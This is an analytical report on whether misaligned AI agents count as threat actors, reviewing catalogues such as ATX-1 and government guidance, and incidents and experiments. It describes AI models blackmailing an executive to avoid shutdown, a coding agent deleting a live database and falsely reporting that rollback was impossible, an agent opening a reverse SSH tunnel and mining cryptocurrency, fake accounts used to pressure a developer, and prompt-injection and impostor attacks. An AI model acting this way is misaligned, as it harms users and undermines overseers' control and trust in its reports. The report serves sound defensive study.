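| MAESTRO (Huang's version) | Component | Target, sometimes tool | The false report fits Repudiation; the decision to delete has no entry |
| Microsoft | Type of failure | Target or tool; misalignment is an effect | Excessive agency or misinterpretation of instructions |
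| Google | Risk | Source of the harmful action, whatever the cause | Rogue actions |
| AWS | Agency and autonomy | Target and possible actor | Scope 3, as a departure from the original objective |

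## Which frameworks name the AI itself as the source of the threat?

The clearest example is ATX-1, a catalogue from the AEGIS Initiative, a small organisation. It states that the agent "IS the threat source". Government and industry texts from 2026 are more cautious. They cover harm that an agent can do without an attacker, but classify it as a risk of the agent's behaviour, and most of their detailed examples still involve an attacker.

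### Capability without authority

The AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) is meant as a companion to MITRE's two catalogues. Its authors describe ATT&CK as covering human adversaries who attack computers and ATLAS as covering human adversaries who attack AI systems. ATX-1 then covers agents that act outside their limits. (This undersells ATLAS, which also covers attackers who use AI as a tool.)

ATX-1 is based on the distinction between an agent's capability, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, and its authority, which is the particular task that a particular person has delegated to it at a particular time. The standard example is an agent that deletes emails because its tool allows it, without approval from anyone who has the right to give it.

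The distinction between capability and authority is older than AI agents. Hardy's compiler could write to the billing file, but nobody had meant it to do so on a user's behalf. The distinction is also harder to apply than it looks. The cost-cutting agent in version (c) of the backup example was clearly capable of deleting current backups. Under ATX-1's definition it probably lacked authority, because nobody had delegated that deletion to it. But settling the question would require carefully written delegations, and a company that had written them would probably have protected the backups too.

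ATX-1 traces its failures to five root causes:

- **No stakeholder model:** The agent has no reliable record of who may tell it to do what.
- **No self-model:** It has no formal picture of its own limits, so it can't tell "I can do this" from "I should do this".
- **No private deliberation surface:** It has nowhere to think about its rules before it acts.
- **Structural prompt injection:** Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.
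- **No environment model:** The software that checks the agent's actions doesn't fully understand what the computer will do with them.

All five root causes in ATX-1 are things the system lacks, and none is an aim. ATX-1 therefore has no root cause for an agent that understands its own limits well and still decides to exceed them.

### Ten classes of failure

MITRE's tactics are an adversary's goals, but ATX-1's are classes of failure.

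| Tactic | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Authority Boundary Violation (TA001) | The agent obeys someone with no right to instruct it, or exceeds its mandate |
| Disproportionate Execution (TA002) | The agent does far more damage than the task could justify |
| Resource Exhaustion (TA003) | The agent uses computing power or storage without limit |
| Unauthorized Disclosure (TA004) | The agent gives information to the wrong people |
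| Identity and Authority Confusion (TA005) | The agent mistakes who is instructing it |
| Governance State Corruption (TA006) | Someone, possibly the agent, changes its rules without permission |
| Cross-Agent Propagation (TA007) | Unsafe practices spread between agents |
| False Completion Reporting (TA008) | The agent reports a success that didn't happen |
| Provider Constraint Opacity (TA009) | A hidden limit set by the model's provider makes a task fail |
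| Act Beyond Governance Interpretation (TA010) | Control software approves an action that turns out to have a different effect |

An investigator can't use these to work out what happened before a deletion, because they aren't stages of an attack. But they suit a case like the cost-cutting agent's, where there was no earlier intrusion to find.

TA010 came from the AEGIS Initiative's tests of its own control software in March 2026. In this threat, the software detects, approves and logs an action but misinterprets it. A company that relies on such software therefore can't treat a clean log as proof that nothing went wrong.

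### Two techniques in full

Each ATX-1 technique has a description, a supporting case, one or more root causes and a mitigation. Many also link to OWASP's list for language-model applications.

Non-Owner Instruction Compliance (T1001), which falls under TA001, occurs when an agent carries out a destructive or high-impact instruction from someone who lacks the owner's authority. In the supporting case, a user tells an email agent to delete emails, and it complies although the owner hasn't authorised any deletion. The root cause is that the agent lacks a stakeholder model. As a mitigation, the system checks a formal ranking of owner, operator and user before any destructive action. The related OWASP risk is Excessive Agency.

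The user in T1001 doesn't have to be malicious. A colleague from another department who asks the backup agent to free up space could cause the same failure. The cost-cutting agent doesn't fit T1001 because its instruction came from the company itself.

In Irreversible Collateral Action (T2001), a technique under TA002, the agent permanently deletes or changes something when a reversible step, such as archiving, would have met the goal. In the supporting case, an agent permanently deletes emails for a user who only wants less clutter. The root cause is the missing self-model, which leaves the agent unable to weigh the severity of an action against the need for it. The mitigation requires explicit confirmation and a demonstration that no reversible alternative would work before the agent takes an irreversible action. This technique also links to Excessive Agency.

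T2001 fits the cost-cutting agent better than any threat entry in ATLAS or MAESTRO. The agent could have compressed the backups or moved them to cheaper storage, and the mitigation would have these options considered before the deletion. The mitigation is weak because ATX-1 doesn't specify who supplies or checks the demonstration. An agent that falsely reports compressing old files could also falsely report that no cheaper storage was available.

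T2001 also fits the agent that misread a date, because a deletion with a recovery period would have satisfied its standing order. The technique describes an avoidable loss, whether the agent caused it deliberately or by mistake.

### A hazard, an actor, or both

The AEGIS Initiative calls the agent the source of the threat but says "there is no malicious intent". It attributes harm to a capable agent's lack of constraints, which is how a safety engineer would describe a hazard, such as a saw without a guard. A threat actor needn't be malicious, but it needs an aim, and many ATX-1 techniques involve no relevant aim. For example, two agents stuck in an endless conversation (T3002) aren't trying to waste computing power.

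Other passages make the agent sound much more like an intruder. Three of the four technique names under TA010 begin with "Exploit" or "Inject". The explanation of TA010 also refers to TA009 as "Evade Detection or Oversight", although TA009's own entry is titled Provider Constraint Opacity. The first title describes an agent escaping its overseers, while the second describes a hidden limit that causes the agent to fail. On a separate page about version 2.1, the AEGIS Initiative describes the tactics as "categories of adversarial intent", a description that the version 2.2 text explicitly rejects.

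A companion document, the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS ATM-1 Threat Actors & Adversary Models* (2026), is less ambiguous and lists "Malicious AI/LLM Agent" as the fifth of its five threat actors. This agent has its own valid credentials and limited access to audit records. It probes the rules for gaps and combines low-risk actions into high-impact ones. Its motives include gaining independence from human oversight and acquiring resources for its own improvement or survival. Someone may have trained it for hostile purposes, but the entry doesn't require that.

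An assessor could easily rate this agent on NIST's 2012 scales for capability and intent. The entry is thinly supported, though, because it cites only OWASP's language-model list, which treats excessive agency as a fault in the system around the model. The entry's motives also don't fit the cost-cutting agent, which was trying to lower a bill and wasn't seeking independence. The AEGIS Initiative has one document for agents without bad intentions and another for agents with very bad ones, and the cost-cutting agent falls somewhere between them.

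### The cases behind ATX-1

ATX-1 rests largely on one study. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, report eleven cases from two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a handful of agents in a laboratory. They set out to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Several of the case descriptions in ATX-1 don't match the study:

| Case | ATX-1's version | Shapira and colleagues' version |
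|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent permanently deleted emails to clear clutter | Someone wanted one secret email gone. The agent had no delete tool, so it reset its local mail setup, and the email survived |
| 2 | The agent obeyed an instruction embedded in a document | People asked the agents directly |
| 6 | The agent received no error signal and reported success | The provider's system returned "unknown error" |
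| 7 | The agent pressured a user with guilt-laden health messages | A researcher used guilt to pressure the agent |
| 9 | The agent copied another agent's practices and broke its own rules | One agent taught another to download research papers, and they succeeded |

The error in case 1 matters most, because the case supports both T1001 and T2001 and closely resembles the catalogue's standard example. The real agent could not delete email, but it could break its owner's mail setup, and it did so without the owner's approval. The distinction between capability and authority therefore still holds, even though the example is wrong. ATX-1 also describes the outcome inconsistently, as permanent deletion of the emails under T2001 and as a deletion that only partly succeeded under T8001.

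The AEGIS Initiative adds a technique to its catalogue only if someone has directly observed the failure. By that rule, Social Pressure Escalation (T2002), in which an agent pressures a user, shouldn't be included, because the only evidence for it is Case 7, where a user pressured an agent.

The claim that no external adversary is involved has a larger problem. In nine of the eleven cases, someone other than the agent's owner triggered the behaviour, often by deceiving the agent. Many of these cases are therefore better evidence for the AI as a target or tool than as the source of the threat. At least four technique descriptions also depend on deception or tampering. In Display Name Authority Claim (T5002), for example, an attacker or another agent poses as someone the agent trusts. In ATM-1, the AEGIS Initiative cites the same study as evidence about compromised agents, which it lists separately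 from malicious AI.

ATX-1 also changes one of the root causes that Shapira and colleagues describe. According to ATX-1, current systems give agents no private space in which to reason. Shapira and colleagues write that many models can reason without showing it to users, but they are concerned that agents leak information anyway because they don't keep track of who can see which channel.

The study supports some of the catalogue's entries. It describes agents that left background processes running indefinitely (T3001) and one that reported deleting a secret that was still there (T8001).

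The numbering is less reliable. The AEGIS Initiative claims 29 techniques, but the catalogue has full entries for only 24. One of the missing techniques, T9002, has two sub-techniques but no entry of its own. The identifiers also overlap with MITRE's. ATX-1 uses T1003 for mass messages sent under a false identity, while ATT&CK uses it for stealing passwords from an operating system. The AEGIS Initiative hopes people will log both sets of identifiers in the same security software, where the overlap could cause confusion.

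The AEGIS Initiative reports that its own testers tried 25 of the 29 techniques and found no gaps, and takes this as confirmation that the catalogue is complete. But testers who work through a list are unlikely to find techniques missing from it. Every technique is also linked to a mitigation in the organisation's own control protocol, so the organisation has an interest in the result. Teams can reasonably borrow the question behind T2001, whether a reversible step would be enough, without relying on ATX-1's account of the evidence.

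### Six national agencies on behaviour risks

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has much more institutional backing. The Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April.

The guidance sorts risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Behaviour risks include goal misalignment, deception and unexpected capabilities, none of which requires an attacker. One example, much like the cost-cutting agent, is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause restarts. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

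However, the main scenario for behaviour risks does involve an attacker. A malicious insider asks an update agent, in the same request, to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both, which makes it a confused deputy. The "Rogue agents" entry, listed under structural risks, covers compromised agents in multi-agent systems. The agencies also use "insider threat" for a compromised agent that an attacker exploits. A reader who looks up only those two terms will miss the uptime example.

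The agencies' announcements differ in the same way. NSA's summary of behaviour risks covers only misalignment, deception and unexpected capabilities, and does not mention attackers. CISA (2026) mentions "emergent behaviors" but not misaligned goals.

The advice to organisations is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and deleting critical records should require it. Organisations should also compare an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline and check its reports against system logs. The log check would have exposed the cost-cutting agent's false report, but only after the deletion.

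The agencies recommend OWASP's and MITRE's catalogues for threat modelling, but caution that OWASP's 2025 language-model list and MITRE's ATLAS focus on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This caution was already somewhat out of date for ATLAS, because MITRE had added fourteen agent techniques seven months earlier. The agencies also describe the gap only as missing attacks, although no ATLAS technique corresponds to their own category of goal misalignment.

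They do suggest a method that could fill that gap, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system, including the people in it, as well as faulty parts. A team names the losses it wants to prevent, maps who or what controls each process, and asks when a command would be unsafe. For the backup agent, "delete" is unsafe whenever the backup is still needed. The team can write that down without knowing whether the command will come from an injected invoice, a misread date or a savings target. It can then work through the possible causes, whether or not they involve an attacker.

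The Directorate has since applied the misalignment category to a real incident. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user had asked for the bookings but hadn't approved those steps. In separate advice that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and ways to halt an agent.

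### NIST's request and its standards work

NIST's January 2026 request for information includes uncompromised models as its third class of risk. The request seeks evidence from organisations and imposes no duties on them. It covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems, which clearly includes the backup agent.

The request mentions misalignment in its background section, but none of the numbered questions is specifically about it. The question most relevant to the cost-cutting agent is about ways to roll back an agent's unwanted actions. NIST included it among the questions that respondents with little time should answer first. Rollback works whatever the agent's reason for acting, as long as the agent can't also delete the backup.

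Wallsten and Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that the request drew more than 80 substantive comments. Riggs and colleagues report in NIST's summary that commenters saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents. Commenters wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

NIST also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as agent identity, authorisation and security. Several of the attacks in their study succeeded because an agent failed to recognise an impostor, and better identity standards would help with that. Those standards would do little about the cost-cutting agent, which acted under its own identity on a genuine instruction. Authorisation standards could help more if they let a company grant permission for a purpose, such as removing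 expired backups, as well as for an action.

### The AI industry's brief on misaligned actions

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* names "misaligned agent actions" as the chief new security challenge. These are consequential actions outside the intended scope of an agent's deployment. They can result from misaligned instructions, hostile input or errors that build up over many steps, so they can occur without an attacker.

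None of the three causes is the model's own goal. But elsewhere the brief mentions agents that fulfil a harmless request in a way the user didn't intend, which describes the cost-cutting agent well. It also warns that agents inside an organisation can "potentially pose insider threats", but doesn't specify whether these are hijacked agents, misaligned ones or both.

After this broad start, the Forum concentrates on prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools, all of which involve attackers. It suggests that the same defences may also prevent accidental harm. Some of them can, such as requiring confirmation before irreversible actions, but the Forum worries that people who click through these requests create only an illusion of oversight.

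Other defences in the brief are much more specific to attacks. One is to avoid giving any agent all three parts of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A company could remove the last two from its backup agent and still lose the backups, because the agent needs only the files and permission to delete them. CaMeL, a design that tracks where each piece of data came from, has the same limitation. It can stop an agent from following instructions in an invoice, but not from deleting backups to meet the savings target, because the target came from a trusted source.

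The Forum recognises part of this gap in its list of open research problems. It calls for standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks "even when no adversarial inputs are present".

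## What evidence is there that agents cause harm without an attacker?

Agents have caused harm in real use without an attacker, and in experiments models have chosen harmful actions that nobody asked for. The evidence is much weaker on how often this happens, and on whether the agents in the real incidents were pursuing an aim or had made a mistake.

Incidents show that a harm occurs outside the laboratory, but investigators often can't establish why the agent acted as it did. Experiments are better at showing why, because researchers can change one condition at a time, but an agent's behaviour in a fictional company is weak evidence of how often agents do the same in real use. Aggregate evidence, such as incident counts and reviews of a developer's risks, comes closest to showing how often harm occurs, though it covers only cases that somebody noticed and recorded.

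### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. Asked to explain, the agent replied that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty.

Help Net Security adds that the agent fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep development and live databases apart.

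There was no attacker, so the case is evidence that agents can cause harm without one. It is unclear whether this agent was more like the one that deleted backups to cut costs or the one that misread a date. It went ahead after being told to change nothing, which suggests more than an honest mistake. But the instruction was part of a long conversation, and models sometimes fail to apply earlier text. The agent's statement about the rollback could have been a lie or a wrong guess about how the database worked.

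The agent's talk of panic doesn't settle this, because a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to what caused the action. This ambiguity may be partly why OWASP filed the case under two categories.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

Alibaba's ROME is a model for coding and other work with software tools. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes what went wrong during those attempts.

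Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, the team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the model's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

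In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. The tunnel is an outgoing connection that allows remote access to the machine, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in any prompt or required for the tasks.

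The developers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training. "Instrumental" usually means useful for some further goal, but it is hard to see how mining would help an agent pass a coding test. Their account doesn't include the number of affected episodes or identify the outside address.

The agent could instead have been the victim of a supply chain attack. The developers built many of the training tasks from public code, and some public software packages contain hidden mining programs or open connections to an attacker. An agent that installed such a package would also have started the steps that led to the traffic. The developers describe the agent as acting "proactively", and nothing in their account points to a malicious package, but they don't explain how they ruled one out. The case is therefore good evidence of harm that nobody requested, but weaker evidence that the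 agent had an aim of its own.

The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely. It planted the hazards using hijacked instructions, malicious files and rigged tools. Many of the tasks therefore simulate an attacker, although the team had found none behind the original incident.

### Binance, where the attackers hijacked the company's AI

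By contrast, hackers were behind the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance's own account of the hack includes a sham recruitment process, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

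The AI was a target when the attackers took control of it, and it became a tool when it helped them go further. As with the backup agent that read the injected invoice, the harmful aim came from outside. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in November 2026 that the other steps needed no AI, and that the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool to hijack.

If that is right, the theft is a strong argument for limiting what internal agents can access, but it is not evidence that agents cause harm without an attacker. The loss was far larger than in the Replit or ROME cases, so attacks look like the bigger problem if incidents are ranked by size of loss.

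### Agents of Chaos

The AEGIS Initiative based much of its catalogue on the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, which mostly provides evidence about attacks. The researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared chat server, and most handled email. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

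Many attempts to break these agents worked. One agent refused to reveal a social security number but, when asked for the contents of the email containing it, sent the whole text. Another accepted an impostor as its owner because the impostor had copied the owner's display name and opened a new private channel. The agent then deleted its own memory files at the impostor's request.

In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down.

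Some harm in the study had no attacker behind it, although it is easy to miss because it appears inside other cases:

- An agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them later used this real lapse to pressure the agent into larger and larger concessions.
- An agent that was supposed to compare notes with another mistook its own messages for those of a twin. It posted its source code publicly to compare the two.
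- An agent that had to watch one file for changes created two background programs with no stopping point, then reported that the setup was complete.

These look like mistakes. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to expose anyone or waste computing power, or that they would have tried another route if someone had blocked them.

The agents also rarely pursued goals on their own, although they could schedule tasks and the software woke them every thirty minutes by default. They usually asked for instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Buggy scheduling software may explain part of this. Either way, the study provides little evidence about agents that work unsupervised for days.

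The study also has no control group. Shapira and colleagues describe five attempts that the agents resisted, including one where an agent rejected more than fourteen variations of the same trick, but did not record every failed attempt. The eleven cases therefore can't show what share of failures involve an attacker.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known experiment on harm without an attacker. It placed sixteen models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, control of an email account, and a reason to turn against the company, which either planned to replace the model or had taken a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

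In the blackmail scenario, the model read in the company's emails that an executive was going to shut it down that afternoon. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it threatened to expose the affair:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
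| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The models did nothing harmful in the control condition, which removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals. Either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, which suggests that they were responding to the threat or the conflict rather than being careless with private information.

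Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people respond to human-like descriptions of AI, reprints the passage. Whether or not "deliberate" is the right word, the model chose the harmful course of action, so it was an actor by the test of who set the harmful aim. This case is much closer to the cost-cutting agent than anything in the laboratory study of OpenClaw agents is.

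### Are the scenarios too contrived?

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed a scenario that led naturally to blackmail. The model learned about its replacement and the affair from a small set of emails, and it had few other ways to protect its goal. A real inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, and a real employee in this position could complain to somebody. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that placing the important facts so close together may have made blackmail unusually salient.

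The control condition partly addresses this, because models that blackmailed people whenever they came across a secret would have done so there too. But removing the threat also removes the plot, so the control can't distinguish a model that protects its goal from one that continues a familiar kind of story. A company might not care about the difference if the email gets sent, but it matters for predicting how the model will behave in situations that don't resemble a thriller.

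When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real before acting, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were recognising the test and playing along. The result isn't conclusive, because the model's stated belief may not have driven its behaviour, but it suggests that tests could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

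Anthropic wrote in the post that it knew of no instances of this behavior in real deployments. It said it had designed the scenarios to find out what models might do before companies gave them more freedom. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but it is also why the 96% figure should not be treated as a forecast.

People who take these results seriously don't necessarily think most models are dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) links to the blackmail study as an example of "some issues" but considers most current models "pretty well aligned". evhub is mainly worried about future models.

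### When tests of newer models reached real people

In some 2026 tests, the victims were real rather than invented, though only by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models.

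These incidents had no outside attacker, but they aren't clear examples of an AI with its own harmful aim, because the tests called for hacking and the models had been misinformed about where they were. They are more like the misread date, unless a model worked out that the systems were real and carried on.

These incidents are more useful as evidence of how hard it is to find such cases. Anthropic identified the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The scan used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and it missed a set. Anthropic noticed those in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

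Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The first scan gives a more useful rate of three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, but it only applies to hacking tests with a particular fault.

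A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a clearer example of an AI as an actor. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI described the behaviour as unsanctioned, which suggests the model chose this method itself. Because the developer was real, this case is harder to dismiss as a story researchers wrote for the model.

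According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being tested. If training is the reason, the 2025 blackmail rates and the Mythos 5 incident probably overstate the danger from later models, but good test results are weak evidence of how those models behave in actual use if the reason is awareness.

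### What OWASP's 2026 evidence can show

Single cases can't show how much of the harm from agents involves an attacker. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* looks like a better source because it draws on many reports. According to Help Net Security, it catalogues published software flaws, vendors' warnings and reports of breaches, whereas the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list.

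That figure counts categories rather than incidents, and one category could contain hundreds of incidents while another contains only two. It therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection causes 60% of the harm, and it doesn't support Help Net Security's headline that injection "still drives most" failures. The other four of the ten categories don't necessarily describe harm without an attacker, since an attacker can also poison a software package or steal a password.

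The figure doesn't show how many incidents had no attacker. Replit is the only incident without an attacker that Help Net Security describes. The others include postmark-mcp, an add-on tool whose publisher released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line of code that stole data. They also include hackerbot-claw, an automated attack program that broke into open-source projects and needed no human direction after its launch. It fits the role of the outsider's separate AI because somebody launched it to attack other people's systems.

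The available kind of evidence is also skewed towards attacks. The five agent projects with the most security advisories have 118 between them, led by the workflow platform n8n with 57 and Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. Advisories record flaws in software, as does much of the incident data behind OWASP's language-model list, so they will mostly omit cases where an agent uses a valid permission to delete the wrong files.

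Some advisories are relevant to harm both with and without an attacker. One flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let the agent's own output redefine the limits of its sandbox. An attacker could exploit that through an injected instruction, but an agent looking for a way around a restriction could in principle use it too. OWASP similarly argues that an attacker could have exploited the same permissions that Replit's agent misused by itself. The missing count therefore matters less for choosing defences than it might seem.

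### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer assessing its own models can draw on evidence beyond public incidents. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report.

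METR had already assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) when it reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

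They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback, including some to wording and methodology, but write that they changed none of their conclusions. Since the conclusions are fairly critical, the veto doesn't seem to have softened them much. The narrow access is a bigger limitation, because the reviewers couldn't check how completely the report described what Anthropic knew.

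The review is also about catastrophes, so METR's conclusion would hold even if a model deleted a customer's backups every week. If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the conclusion would need revisiting with each stronger model, and it would not be evidence that current models would avoid causing harm if they were able to.

### How common is each role?

The table sorts the main cases by the role the AI played. "Accident" means the AI caused harm but probably wasn't pursuing a harmful aim.

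| Case | Setting | Attacker present? | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Real use | No | Actor or accident |
| ROME | Training | None found | Actor or accident |
| Binance | Real use | Yes | Target, then tool |
| hackerbot-claw | Real use | Yes | Tool |
| Claude's four break-ins | Misconfigured tests | No | Probably accident |
| Mythos 5 and the developer | Test that reached a real person | No | Actor |
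| OpenClaw agents | Laboratory | In most cases | Mostly target |
| Blackmail scenario | Simulation | No | Actor |

In real use, nearly all clear cases of harm are attacks in which the AI is a target or a tool. Harm without an attacker also happens, but the best-documented examples could be accidents. The clear cases of an AI as a threat actor come from tests. A team that plans only from confirmed incidents would therefore spend most of its effort on attackers, which is a sensible priority on present evidence.

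The public record probably understates the harm agents cause without an attacker. A theft of $6.3 billion brings in the police and forces the company to explain itself, but a company whose agent deletes some files can restore them and tell nobody. Replit's case became public mainly because the customer was already posting about the project. Many companies may not notice the harm at all. According to IBM data in OWASP's report, cited by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval.

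Investigators also tend to suspect an attacker first, as Alibaba's team did. If the violations had stopped after one morning, the team might have closed the case as a break-in or a configuration error without identifying ROME as the cause.

Other biases can make these incidents seem more common than they are. A deletion by a "rogue" AI is more newsworthy than another stolen password, so a few cases get a lot of attention. The Replit incident appears in several OWASP documents and many articles, which can make one incident look like a pattern. A company that gave an AI far too much access may also prefer to blame the AI. AI developers now search hundreds of millions of transcripts for misbehaviour, while few ordinary businesses search their logs, so the known cases come disproportionately from AI laboratories.

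New reporting rules may improve documentation a little. New York's RAISE Act gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report certain incidents, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. Neither law is aimed at an ordinary company whose own agent deletes its backups, so incidents like this, which are the most routine kind of harm without an attacker, will probably remain the least documented.

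## Is it right to call a misaligned model a threat actor?

It makes sense to treat a misaligned model as a threat actor when planning defences, but explaining a particular incident that way requires more evidence. Defenders have to plan for agents that choose harmful actions, hide them and get around restrictions, and an agent can do all of this without a human motive. However, most of the bad behaviour Google DeepMind's monitoring has flagged looks more like misunderstanding or overeagerness.

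### The case for the label

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive roles as possible insiders. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. The access is easy to show, since GenAI.mil, a US military AI platform, has over 1.3 million users and models now run on classified networks. The evidence for damaging actions comes mostly from experiments in which models blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They caution that models may not do these things in deployment.

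A faulty backup script has access and can do damage, but that doesn't make it an actor. The cost-cutting agent in version (c) of the backup example differs from a script because it chose the deletion, hid it behind a false report, and might look for another route if someone blocked it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says that human insiders also adapt to defences, and calls personnel security an arms race. Martin used to run the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer is an AI researcher.

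Evidence of concealment is limited. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases with elements of both deception and overreach (an agent knowingly exceeding its task). No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs.

### Rating the agent as an adversary

NIST's scales for capability, intent and targeting are a good test of how well an agent fits the usual idea of an adversary. The capability scale is easy to apply because it includes opportunities to attack, and the cost-cutting agent has many of those while its credentials work.

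Targeting is less informative. The highest rating is for an adversary that persistently pursues one organisation and has studied its critical information. An agent that works for one company and has read all its files could get this rating because of where the company deployed it, without having chosen a target.

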